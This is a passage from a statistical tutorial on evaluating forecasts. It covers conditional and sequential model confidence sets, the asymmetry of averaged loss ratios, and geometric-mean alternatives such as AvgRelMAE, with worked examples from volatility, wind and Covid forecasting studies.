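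Series with large losses dominate a plain average. In Zhao and Qiao's forecasts 22 trading dates ahead, the Korean index accounts for more than a third of their model's average MSE. Dividing each series' losses by a constant fixed before the evaluation, such as the variance of the series in the training data, makes the weights more equal. It also changes which model counts as best on average, so the choice of constant needs a justification. Dividing by the reference model's loss over the evaluation window raises other problems, which the next section explains.

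Series may also have gaps on different dates. Of the 3,531 dates in Zhao and Qiao's data, only 2,870 have a valid observation for all eight markets. Pooling only those dates discards data, but if all dates are pooled, the mix of markets varies from day to day.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) directly compares pooled and separate sets, using nine forecasts of wind gusts at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023. One forecast was the weather service's own set of simulations, and the others corrected it statistically. With losses averaged over all stations, two neural-network methods stay in the set throughout, while the other models drop out over time and never return.

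Only 56 stations show this regular pattern on their own. At 55 others, models that had dropped out return towards the end of the period, after the weather service updated its simulation model in 2021. At the remaining 55, at least one model repeatedly leaves and re-enters the set. The pooled set is a good guide for an agency that must use one method everywhere, but someone who forecasts for a single lighthouse needs the set for that station.

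### Sets for a state known in advance

Calendar windows are a crude way to separate good times from bad ones, because a window may contain both. If one model is better in calm markets and another in crises, their average losses may be equal, and the ordinary set would keep both. Bauer and Kazak's conditional method confidence set gives a separate answer for each state:

1. Define a small number of states that do not overlap, such as calm and crisis. The forecaster must know the current state when making the forecast.
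2. Sort the rows of the loss table by the state at the time of the forecast. If a forecast made in March concerns April, the state in March counts.
3. Run the usual bootstrap and elimination with T_max on each state's table separately.

Each state has its own set of superior models, defined by the expected losses in that state, and the usual large-sample guarantee applies to each state separately. With two states and 95% confidence sets, the probability that both confidence sets contain all the superior models for their states is at least 90% in large samples.

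The proof requires that each state keeps a positive probability of occurring, so that its number of observations grows with the sample. It also excludes expanding estimation windows. Within a state, an expected loss difference may change in size over time but not in sign. This condition is weaker than the ordinary MCS assumption that the expected difference is constant.

In Bauer and Kazak's simulations, ten models had the same expected loss overall, but their ranking reversed between the two states. The ordinary MCS rarely eliminated any of them, as it should. The conditional sets shrank as the sample size and the gaps between models grew.

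Bauer and Kazak also compared their approach with an older one by Giacomini and White, which runs one joint test over all states. If the test rejects, the forecaster picks the model with the lower average loss in each state. They simulated 500 periods with two equally likely states. Model 1 was better by 0.40 in state 1, and model 2 was better by 0.02 in state 2. The joint test rejected in 81% of samples, mostly because of state 1, and the rule then dropped the better model in state 2 in 34% of all samples. A separate test in state 2 rejected in 5%. The joint test has an advantage when the gaps are large in both states. With a gap of 0.30 in each, it rejected in 86% of samples, compared with 66% for the separate tests.

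Precision depends on the number of observations in the state. When state 1 occurred in 20% of periods instead of 50%, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.40 there fell from 88% to 52%.

In their application to bank risk models, Bauer and Kazak compare forecasts of Expected Shortfall at the 2.5% level during periods of stress, which banking regulators define as the 252 days when a risk factor was at its most severe. Only about six of those days should have returns below the 2.5% threshold, so the comparison has little data to rely on. They also used only 100 bootstrap resamples, so a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02. They find that the surviving models differ greatly between stocks and between risk factors, and they read this as a sign that model performance varies, but some of the variation is probably noise.

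The definition of stress also fits the method poorly. The theory assumes that the forecaster knows the state at the time, but nobody can know that a day is among the worst 252 in the sample until the sample ends.

The formula for the sample statistic in the article's appendix has the same misprint as Bernardi and Catania's elimination rule. It uses the variance instead of the standard error.

### Sets that are valid at every date

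Someone who monitors forecasts in real time might recompute the ordinary set after every new outcome and act once it looks decisive. Each recomputation is another chance to drop a best model. Arnold and colleagues simulated 49 forecasters over 1,000 dates and reran the MCS at every date after the first 50, without letting dropped models return. The coverage of the 90% set fell to about 80%.

Sequential model confidence sets have the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, they contain every superior model at all dates at once. The user can therefore check the set every day and stop whenever they like. The guarantee holds in samples of any size, and the method does not use a bootstrap.

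#### What "superior" means when models change

Forecast performance may change during monitoring, so Arnold and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "superior". All three use the expected loss difference on a date, given what was known the day before.

| Type of model | Condition against every rival | Can no model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly superior | The expected loss is no higher on any date | Yes |
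| Uniformly weakly superior | The average expected loss up to each date is no higher, for every date | Yes |
| Weakly superior at date t | The average expected loss up to date t is no higher | No |

A forecaster who is perfect from Monday to Saturday but slightly biased on Sundays illustrates the difference between strong and weak superiority. Some rivals are better on Sundays, so no forecaster is strongly superior. In the simulation, this forecaster still had the lowest average expected loss at every date and was therefore uniformly weakly superior. Weak superiority suits models that improve or deteriorate, because the best model can change from one date to the next.

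#### How evidence accumulates

For strong superiority, the method keeps a running number for each pair of models:

E_ij,t = (1 + λd_ij,1)(1 + λd_ij,2) … (1 + λd_ij,t)

This is an e-process, which works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that model i is worse than model j. If i is never worse in expectation, each factor averages at most 1 and the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α, which is 10 for a 90% set, is at most α.

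The loss differences must have a known bound, |d_ij,t| ≤ c/2, and the stake λ must lie between 0 and 1/c, so that no single bet can bankrupt the gambler.

Suppose there are two models, c is 1, λ is 0.5, and model 1's loss exceeds model 2's by 0.2 in every period. Model 1's wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 each period and passes 10 after 25 periods. If both models might be tied for best, the method has to correct for testing both. It replaces each model's wealth with the smallest average wealth over any group of models that includes it. For model 1, that is the average of its own wealth and model 2's. Since model 2's wealth is close to zero, model 1's has to reach about 20 for the average to pass 10, which takes 32 periods. With more than two models, the method first averages each model's wealth over its rivals.

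The bound is easy to find for some losses. The absolute errors of two forecasts can differ by at most the distance between the forecasts, which is known before the outcome. If the forecasts are 21 and 23, the difference in absolute error lies between −2 and 2. The same holds for quantile losses, up to a constant factor. Squared error has no such bound, because the loss difference grows without limit as the outcome moves away from both forecasts. Arnold and colleagues can still handle squared error if they make an assumption about the tails of the distribution of the loss difference, for example by assuming that forecast errors are normally distributed.

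For weak superiority, the method uses a different number for each pair:

exp(λtΔ̂_ij,t − ψV_ij,t)

Here Δ̂_ij,t is the average loss difference so far, V_ij,t measures how much the differences have varied, and ψ is a constant that depends on λ and c. In effect, the rule excludes model i at date t if this number reaches m(m − 1)/α for some rival j. For nine models and a 90% set, that threshold is 720. If model i later does better and the number falls below the threshold for every rival, the model returns, as models did at the weather stations.

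This version needs one bound that holds on all dates. When the bound varies, as it does for wind forecasts, Arnold and colleagues divide each day's loss difference by that day's bound. This gives every day the same maximum influence and can change which model counts as best.

#### The price of looking every day

The sequential sets are conservative. In the simulation with 49 forecasters, they never dropped the best one in 1,000 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed it in about 100. After 1,000 dates they still contained 8.4 forecasters on average, and the rerun MCS generally gave smaller sets. A researcher whose study has a fixed end date therefore has little reason to give up the ordinary procedure, if its assumptions are reasonable and they compute the set only once.

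The sequential version is useful for comparing forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States. Arnold and colleagues compared six models from June 2020 to early 2024, scoring several quantiles of each forecast on a logarithmic scale. Two combinations of many teams' forecasts stayed in the 90% set throughout. An epidemiological model, PSI-draft, dropped out before the naive baseline, which uses the latest week's deaths as its central forecast. Another, MOBS-gleam, would probably have dropped out by about the end of 2021, well before the pandemic ended, when health agencies could have acted on the result.

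## Why averaged loss ratios can exceed one for two models at once

Researchers who compare models over several windows or series often summarize each model by the plain mean of its relative losses. The study of ten exchange-traded funds mentioned at the start has a row of these averages at the bottom of its tables.

Two models can each have an average loss ratio above 1 when the other is the reference. A model can also average above 1 against a reference that has a higher total loss. An average above 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse than the reference.

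### Each model as the other's reference

Suppose models A and B make forecasts over two windows of equal length.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE of A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| MSE of B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A relative to B | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| B relative to A | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

A had half of B's loss in one window and twice B's loss in the other, so the averaged ratio makes either model look 25% worse when the other is the reference. The ratios favour neither model, but B has the lower total loss, at 4 against A's 5.

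Averaged loss ratios can exceed 1 for both models because the ratio scale is asymmetric around 1. Starting from a ratio of 1, halving a model's loss lowers the ratio by 0.5, while doubling it raises the ratio by 1. The ratio cannot fall below 0, even for a perfect forecast, but it has no upper limit. A model therefore needs two windows with half the reference's loss to offset one window with double the reference's loss.

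Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, give the same example with MAE ratios of 1/2 and 2. They conclude that averaging the ratios gives more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones, which favours the reference model, so an average above 1 does not necessarily mean the reference was more accurate.

The same problem affects comparisons of computer systems. Amaral (2024), in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, uses made-up running times for four programs on an old and a new system. The new system is 2.6 times faster by the average speed-up and 2.6 times slower by the average of the inverse ratios. Speed-ups of 5, 5, 1/5 and 1/5 would produce these averages. The new system is 1.6 times faster by the total time for all four programs.

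### Why both averages cannot be below 1

Let r_k be A's loss divided by B's in window k, for K windows. B's loss divided by A's is then 1/r_k. Multiplying the two averages gives

mean(r) × mean(1/r) = (1/K²) × the sum of r_i/r_j over all i and j

The sum has K² terms. The K terms with i = j all equal 1. The others form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, r_i/r_j and r_j/r_i. If x is one member of a pair, the other is 1/x, and

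x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x ≥ 0

so each pair adds up to at least 2. The whole sum is therefore at least K + K(K − 1) = K², and the product of the averages is at least 1. It equals 1 only if the ratio is the same in every window.

The product of the two averages is at least 1, so they can both exceed 1 but cannot both be below it. This holds for any positive loss, including MSE and MAE.

An average below 1 is therefore more informative than an average above 1. If A's loss relative to B's averages 0.95, then B's relative to A's must average at least 1/0.95, or 1.053, and both averages favour A. If A's average is 1.05, B's can be anything from 0.952 upwards, so it may also exceed 1, which would favour A.

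A model can have an average loss ratio below 1 and still have a higher total loss than the reference. Suppose the reference has losses of 1 and 10 in two windows, and a model's ratios are 0.5 and 1.4. The ratios average 0.95, but the model's total loss is 14.5, compared with 11 for the reference.

The product of the averages also equals 1 minus the covariance between r and 1/r. That covariance is negative whenever the ratio varies, because 1/r falls as r rises. In the example with A and B, the covariance is −0.5625, so the product is 1.5625, or 1.25 squared. The averages rise further as the ratio varies more between windows.

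### Two models with the same reference

Most tables have only one reference model, so readers never see the reverse ratios. Suppose a reference R and two models, A and B, have these losses over two windows:

| Model | Loss, window 1 | Loss, window 2 | Total loss | Ratio, window 1 | Ratio, window 2 | Average of ratios | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
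| A | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.8 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

The average of ratios ranks R first, B second and A last, while total loss ranks them in the opposite order. A has the lowest total loss, 36% below the reference's, but the average of ratios makes it look 25% worse than the reference.

The last column is a model's total loss divided by the reference's total loss. It uses the same two ratios as the average, but weights them by the reference's loss:

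ratio of averages = w_1r_1 + … + w_Kr_K, where w_k is the reference's loss in window k divided by its total loss

This follows because the reference's loss times the ratio is the model's own loss. Here the weights are 1/11 and 10/11, so A's ratio of averages is 2 × 1/11 + 0.5 × 10/11 = 7/11, or about 0.64. The plain average gives each window a weight of 1/2, although the reference's loss was ten times as large in the second window.

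Amaral compares taking the plain average to averaging a shop's discounts on different items. If a customer buys one cheese priced at 10 euros with 50% off and another at 90 euros with 10% off, the average discount is 30%. But the bill is 5 + 81 = 86 euros, which is only 14% off the total price.

The gap between the two summaries has a simple formula:

average of ratios − ratio of averages = −cov(r, L_R) / mean(L_R)

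where L_R is the reference's loss. For A, the covariance between the ratio and the reference's loss is −3.375 and the reference's mean loss is 5.5. The gap is therefore 0.61, which is the difference between 1.25 and 0.64. The two summaries agree if the reference's loss is the same in every window, or if the ratio is.

A negative covariance is common, partly because the reference's loss is also the denominator of the ratio. If the reference happens to forecast unusually well in one window, its loss there is low and every rival's ratio is high. The plain average weights all windows equally, so one such window can raise every rival's average ratio above 1.

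The choice of reference can also change the order of the other two models. Each row of this table uses a different model as the reference:

| Reference | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| A | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| B | 1.11 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

B looks better than A when R is the reference, but A looks better than B when A or B is the reference. A also has a lower total loss than B. As in the first example, R and A each look 25% worse than the other by average loss ratio, but R's total loss is 57% higher than A's.

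### How large the effect is

In practice, the size of the effect depends mainly on how much the ratio varies between windows or series. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of A's loss to B's is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². In the median window the ratio is e^μ, so a negative μ means that A usually has the lower loss. The expected values are

E(r) = e^(μ + σ²/2) and E(1/r) = e^(−μ + σ²/2)

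Both average ratios exceed 1 when μ lies between −σ²/2 and σ²/2, so each model looks worse than the other.

| σ | Range of about two thirds of the ratios when μ = 0 | Expected average in both directions when μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 1.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 1.133 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 1.649 |

For example, suppose A's loss is 10% below B's in the median window and σ is 0.5. A's ratio to B then averages 0.9 × 1.133, or 1.02, and B's ratio to A averages 1.26. A reader who sees only A's average would conclude that A is slightly worse. If σ were 0.1, A's average would be 0.905, close to the median ratio of 0.9.

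These are expected values, and an average over a few windows can be far from them. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, the average over ten independent windows has a standard error of about 0.19, which is larger than the bias of 0.13. Averaging over more windows reduces the standard error but not the bias.

#### Equally accurate forecasts

The ratio of two models' MSEs varies even if the models are equally accurate, because each MSE comes from a limited number of periods. Suppose both models have independent normal errors with mean zero and the same variance, and each window has n periods. The ratio then follows an F distribution with n and n degrees of freedom, and its expected value is n/(n − 2) for n > 2.

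If the error variance is 1, the MSEs in the numerator and denominator both have an expected value of 1. But the expected value of the denominator's reciprocal is n/(n − 2), because an MSE below 1 raises the reciprocal by more than an MSE equally far above 1 lowers it. The expected ratio is therefore 1.25 for n = 10 and 1.008 for n = 250.

With ten periods per window, a model's expected ratio is below 1 only if its true MSE is more than 20% below the reference's. A model whose true MSE is 15% lower would have an expected ratio of 0.85 × 1.25, or about 1.06.

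The errors of real forecasting models are usually correlated, which reduces the effect. If the two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, one model's error is ρ times the other's plus an independent part with variance 1 − ρ². Only the independent part makes the ratio vary, and the expected ratio becomes

1 + 2(1 − ρ²)/(n − 2)

| Periods per window, n | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
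| 5 | 1.667 | 1.127 | 1.065 |
| 10 | 1.250 | 1.048 | 1.024 |
| 20 | 1.111 | 1.021 | 1.011 |
| 60 | 1.034 | 1.007 | 1.003 |
| 250 | 1.008 | 1.002 | 1.001 |

When two models use nearly the same data and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the bias is about a tenth as large as it is for models with uncorrelated errors. The bias is therefore larger for a reference that works very differently from the candidates, such as a no-change forecast, than for one from the same family. A single table may include models both similar and dissimilar to the reference, and the bias is then largest for the least similar.

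Two common features of forecasting data make the effect larger than this table suggests:

- **Errors that persist.** If the errors of twelve-month forecasts are sums of twelve independent monthly surprises, a 60-month window behaves like about eight independent periods. For two unrelated models, the expected ratio is then roughly 1.3 instead of 1.03.
- **Occasional very large errors.** For independent errors the excess over 1 is roughly (κ − 1)/n, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3. With a kurtosis of 10 and 250 periods, the excess is about 3.6% instead of 0.8%.

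The same happens with MAE, but the effect is smaller because absolute errors vary less than squared errors. With independent normal errors and ten periods, the expected loss ratio between two equally accurate models is about 1.06 for MAE and 1.25 for MSE. With 250 periods, the expected MAE ratio is about 1.002.

These formulas cover only sampling noise. The ratio may also vary because one model is truly better on some series and worse on others, and longer windows do not remove that variation. In the first example, if A were truly better in window 1 and truly worse in window 2, both averages could still be 1.25 after ten thousand periods in each window.

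### Ratios of single periods

Some researchers divide the errors period by period and average the ratios, so each window is one period long. The formula n/(n − 2) then no longer applies, because the expected ratio is infinite. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) note in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that ratios of individual errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance.

Periods in which the reference's error is close to zero inflate the average. If two models have independent normal errors with equal variance, the ratio of their absolute errors exceeds 10 in about 6.3% of periods and 100 in about 0.64%, or about six periods in 1,000. With squared errors, those six ratios would exceed 10,000 and add at least 60 to the average, although the models are equally accurate. Averaging over more periods does not help, because it also brings in more extreme ratios. Correlation between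 the errors reduces the typical ratio, but the mean ratio is still infinite.

In the five-day electricity example, the ratios of B's squared error to A's are 0.11, 0.25, 0, 1.96 and 0.25, which average 0.51. By that measure B has about half of A's loss, yet B's MSE is 2% higher than A's. The average of the reverse ratios, A's squared error over B's, is undefined because B's forecast was exactly right on day 3, which makes that day's denominator zero.

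Forecasts with zero error are common in some data. A no-change reference forecast has zero error whenever a series repeats its last value, and Hyndman and Koehler found infinite or undefined values in several standard accuracy measures for this reason. Of the 6,882 statistical forecasts in Davydenko and Fildes's data, 47 had an error of zero. Dropping such periods makes the calculation possible, but it removes the periods in which the reference did best.

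Averaging losses within each window before dividing makes a tiny denominator much less likely, but Davydenko and Fildes point out that short series can still have very small reference MAEs. The resulting large ratios then dominate the average.

### Volatility forecasts for 29 stocks

Most papers use only one reference model, so they don't print enough ratios to show the effect. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, use every model as the reference in turn. They forecast the next day's realized variance, the sum of squared five-minute returns, for 29 large US stocks, and evaluate the forecasts on the last 847 days of their data. Each row of their table has a different reference, each column has a different model, and each cell is the average of 29 MSE ratios, one per stock.

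In the comparison that uses only past volatility as a predictor, two of the models are identical, which leaves 21 distinct models and 210 pairs. In two pairs, both of the mirrored cells exceed 1:

| Pair | Second model relative to first | First model relative to second |
|---|---|---|
| HARQ and gradient boosting | 1.015 | 1.008 |
| SHAR and adaptive lasso | 1.002 | 1.002 |

HARQ and SHAR extend the HAR regression. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and adaptive lasso shrinks the coefficients of a regression. With HARQ as the reference, gradient boosting looks 1.5% worse, and with gradient boosting as the reference, HARQ looks 0.8% worse. HAR and ridge regression, which also shrinks coefficients, come close to being a third pair with both ratios above 1, at 1.000 and 1.001. No pair has both ratios below 1, which the proof rules out.

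The effect is small here because each MSE covers 847 days, but it is larger than the roughly 0.2% that sampling noise would produce over that many days with independent normal errors. Large errors in turbulent periods and real differences between stocks probably account for the rest. If the ratios are roughly lognormal, σ² is the log of the product of the two averages, which implies a σ of about 0.15 for HARQ and gradient boosting.

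The forecasts of average volatility over the next month show the effect much more clearly. By the same count, both mirrored cells exceed 1 in 28 of the 210 pairs. These are some of them, again using only past volatility as a predictor:

| Pair | Second model relative to first | First model relative to second |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression and bagging | 1.077 | 1.086 |
| Elastic net and bagging | 1.059 | 1.103 |
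| LogHAR and SHAR | 1.029 | 1.037 |
| HAR and random forest | 1.019 | 1.060 |
| HAR and a four-layer neural network | 1.027 | 1.025 |

Bagging and random forests average many decision trees grown on resampled data, elastic net combines two ways of shrinking coefficients, and LogHAR is HAR in logarithms. Ridge regression and bagging each look about 8% worse than the other, and their average loss ratios imply a σ of about 0.40. σ is probably larger at this horizon because the 847 test days contain only about 38 separate months, and because a regression and a set of decision trees make quite different forecasts.

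Using only one reference model can give a misleading ranking, as it does for HAR and the random forest. A table with HAR as the only reference would show the forest at 1.019, or 2% worse on average. With the forest as the reference, HAR is 6% worse on average. If the ratios are lognormal, the median ratio of the forest's MSE to HAR's is the square root of 1.019/1.060, or 0.98. The forest would then have a slightly lower MSE than HAR on the typical stock, even though its average ratio to HAR is above one.

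Most of the day-ahead conclusions don't depend on which model is the reference. Christensen and colleagues find that the basic HAR beats three of its extensions when the only predictors are past volatility. The average loss ratios of LevHAR, SHAR and HARQ relative to HAR are 1.073, 1.009 and 1.059. HAR's averages relative to them are 0.947, 0.994 and 0.968, so both calculations favour HAR. The eight neural networks average between 0.954 and 0.990 relative to HAR, so by the proof, the reverse averages must exceed 1.

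When the gap between two models is large, both averages favor the same model. When the month-ahead models also use nine other predictors, such as implied volatility and an index of business conditions, the random forest's loss averages 0.604 relative to HAR, and HAR's averages 1.705 relative to the forest. The size of the gap still depends on the reference, because 1/0.604 is 1.66 rather than 1.705. In the same comparison, ridge regression and HAR each average above one relative to the other. Ridge averages 1.111 relative to HAR, which on its own would suggest that ridge is clearly worse, and HAR averages 1.012 relative to ridge.

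## Choosing an average and applying the confidence set to relative losses

Researchers use the plain mean and three other methods to combine loss ratios. The choice of method can change which of two models looks better. In this example, a model and a reference both forecast five series measured in the same units.

| Series | Reference's loss | Model's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
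| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| Total | 40 | 38.6 | |

The model has a lower loss than the reference on four of the five series and in total. On series 1 both losses are small, but the model's is three times the reference's.

| Summary | Model relative to reference | Reference relative to model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
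| Ratio of averages | 0.965 | 1.036 | How do the total losses compare? |
| Average of ratios | 1.310 | 0.972 | What is the mean percentage change in loss, counting every series equally? |
| Median ratio | 0.900 | 1.111 | How do the losses compare on the middle series? |
| Geometric mean ratio | 1.131 | 0.885 | By what factor does the loss typically change, if a halving cancels a doubling? |

The ratio of averages suits series in which errors of the same size matter equally, such as electricity demand in several cities. It makes little sense for series in different units, and a few large series can dominate it. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe a forecasting competition with 1,001 series in which one method seemed the most accurate by root mean squared error. A later analysis showed that five of the series dominated that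 ranking.

The average of ratios has the opposite weakness, because a series with a small reference loss can dominate it. Series 1 accounts for 2.5% of the reference's total loss but 46% of the sum of the ratios.

The median ignores how large the worst ratios are, which helps if they are flukes but hides real failures. It can also rank models differently depending on the reference. Suppose the reference's loss is 1 on each of three series, A's losses are 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, and B's are 0.95, 0.8 and 1.9. The median ratio is 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, so A looks better. With A as the reference, B's median ratio is 0.95, so B looks better.

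Armstrong and Collopy tested how consistently such summaries rank forecasting methods across different series. They ranked 11 to 13 methods on separate subsamples of 90 annual and 101 quarterly series and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.58 for the median of the relative absolute errors, 0.53 for their geometric mean and only 0.20 for the root mean squared error. However, the median was of little use for tuning a model because it barely responds to small improvements.

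### The geometric mean and the choice of reference

For K series with ratios r_1 to r_K, the geometric mean ratio is

(r_1 × r_2 × … × r_K)^(1/K) = (geometric mean of the model's losses) / (geometric mean of the reference's losses)

With the geometric mean, changing the reference changes only the denominator, which is the same for every model. The ranking therefore stays the same, and swapping a model with the reference gives the reciprocal of the original average. For this reason, Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for summarising computer speeds relative to a reference machine.

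A consistent ranking can still differ from the ranking by total loss. In the earlier example, R's losses were 1 and 10 and A's were 2 and 5. Both have a geometric mean of √10, so the geometric mean ratio is 1.00 whichever is the baseline, although R's total loss is 57% higher than A's.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made this objection with an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article. Three processors run two programs, which make up 60% and 40% of the workload:

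| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the longest to do the work but ranks as the fastest by the geometric mean. Smith called the geometric mean consistent, but "consistently wrong", and advised adding up the times before dividing by the reference's total.

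Smith's argument assumes that a second of computing time is worth the same in every program. Forecast losses often cannot be compared this way. For example, the sum of a squared error in inflation points and one in thousands of jobs has no meaning, so Smith's objection that the geometric mean can contradict the total does not apply. When losses can be meaningfully added, as with the costs of one company's forecast errors, Smith's advice applies and the ratio of averages is the better summary.

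A reduction in loss from 40 to 20 also counts the same in the geometric mean as one from 10 to 5. For this reason, Armstrong and Collopy considered relative measures typically unsuitable for managers' decisions.

### MASE and its geometric alternative

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the best-known measure that divides losses by those of a reference. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed it in 2006 as a standard for comparing forecasts across series. MASE divides each absolute error by the mean absolute error of a naive no-change forecast over the data used to fit the model, then averages over all forecasts. A MASE of 2 means that the errors are on average about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the fitting data. The denominator is zero only if the series never changed in the fitting data.

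Davydenko and Fildes showed that MASE is a weighted average of ratios. If series i has n_i forecasts and a relative MAE of r_i, then

MASE = (n_1r_1 + … + n_mr_m) / (n_1 + … + n_m)

It therefore has the same asymmetry as the plain mean, and they conclude that it overrates the benchmark. In an earlier working paper, *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) state that MASE can exceed 1 whichever method is the benchmark.

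The working paper also shows how much this can matter. A maker of household products used software to forecast monthly demand for 413 products, and its staff then adjusted many of the forecasts by hand. To test whether the adjustments helped, Davydenko and colleagues divided the adjusted forecasts' errors by the MAE of the software's forecasts, and compared the MASE formula with a geometric mean of the same ratios.

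| Adjustments | Average of relative MAEs | Geometric mean of relative MAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Downward | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| All | 1.02 | 0.90 |

The staff made the forecasts 2% worse by the average of ratios but 10% better by the geometric mean. The gap is about what the lognormal formula in the previous section predicts for σ = 0.5. At that value, the average of ratios is 1.133 times the geometric mean, and 0.90 × 1.133 is 1.02.

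The bias matters when a researcher compares an average ratio with 1, as in this table. It matters less when the researcher compares two models' MASE values, because both models' errors on a series have the same denominator, which acts only as a weight. The 2013 article uses the usual denominator, the naive forecast's past MAE, and on this scale the adjustments lowered MASE from 0.96 to 0.90.

Davydenko and Fildes recommend a weighted geometric mean, which they call AvgRelMAE:

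AvgRelMAE = (r_1^n_1 × … × r_m^n_m)^(1/(n_1 + … + n_m))

The weights give longer series more influence. If one series has 10 forecasts and a ratio of 0.5, and another has 30 forecasts and a ratio of 1.2, AvgRelMAE is 0.96, while the unweighted geometric mean is 0.77. Authors should therefore report which version they use.

The measure requires every MAE to be above zero, since a zero MAE for the method on any one series would make the whole product zero, and a zero MAE for the reference would make it infinite. It can also mislead when series are very short and the two methods' errors have differently shaped distributions. Davydenko and Fildes illustrate the extreme case of one forecast per series, where one method has heavy-tailed errors (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) and the other has normal errors with the same variance. The ratio of their root mean squared errors is 1,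 but the geometric mean of the absolute error ratios is about 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed method, because it has many tiny errors and a few huge ones.

In their experiments with MAE, this bias became negligible once each series had more than four forecasts, but it fades more slowly with MSE. For independent errors with kurtosis κ, the expected log of the MSE over n periods is roughly (κ − 1)/(2n) below the log of the true MSE. With 250 periods, a model whose errors have a kurtosis of 10 therefore appears about 1.4% better than an equally accurate model with normal errors.

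### What a recent benchmark reports

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of average in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. Their main measure for point forecasts is MASE, which divides a model's error by the past error of a seasonal forecast. To combine tasks, they divide each model's error on each task by that of the Seasonal Naive baseline, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios, so a geometric mean of 0.80 gives a skill score of 0.20.

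They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task decides the result. The ranking is independent of the baseline only if all ratios stay within these limits. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, they give it the baseline's error, a ratio of 1.

The benchmark also reports win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model has the lower error. Unlike the skill score, a model's average win rate doesn't reflect the size of its wins and changes when new models join the benchmark.

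For each pair of models, Shchur and colleagues compute a 95% interval by resampling the tasks 1,000 times. The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. An ordinary MCS resamples periods instead, so it shows how much the result depends on the time period studied. A researcher could also run the MCS with tasks as rows and log errors as losses, which would compare all the models jointly instead of pair by pair. Blocks of length one would be suitable if the tasks were independent, but tasks from the same field may not be.

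### What the MCS tests when the losses are relative

A researcher who reports ratios may be tempted to run the MCS on them as well. If every model's loss in period t is divided by the reference's loss in that period, the loss difference becomes

(L_i,t − L_j,t) / L_R,t

The null hypothesis is now that this weighted difference averages zero, with the most weight on periods in which the reference did well, so the set of superior models can change with the reference. In the earlier example, the losses were 1 and 10 for R, 2 and 5 for A, and 1.8 and 6 for B. Suppose that the two kinds of window are equally common.

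| Loss that enters the MCS | A minus B, first kind | A minus B, second kind | Mean | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.40 | A |
| Loss divided by R's | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| Loss divided by A's | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 | A |
| Loss divided by B's | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.03 | A |
| Log of the loss | 0.11 | −0.18 | −0.04 | A |

With enough windows and all three models as candidates, the MCS on raw losses would contain only A. The MCS on losses relative to R would contain only R, because the relative losses of A and B both average above 1. R would be selected even though it has the highest total loss of the three.

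Dividing every period's loss by the same number, such as the reference's MSE over the whole sample, does not change the MCS. It scales all the loss differences and their standard errors by the same factor, so the t-statistics stay the same. A table can therefore show loss ratios next to MCS results computed from raw losses.

#### Missing moments

Single-period loss ratios also cause a statistical problem, because they have infinite variance and the bootstrap requires a finite moment of order slightly above two.

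When the reference forecast's error is near zero in one period, that period's loss ratio can be larger than all the others combined. If x is the difference between two models' loss ratios in that period and n is the number of periods, the mean loss difference and its standard error are then both about x/n in size. The t-statistic is close to 1 or −1 however large x is, which is too small to reject equal performance at the 90% level. The model confidence set then tends to keep bad models, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that they are about as good as the rest.

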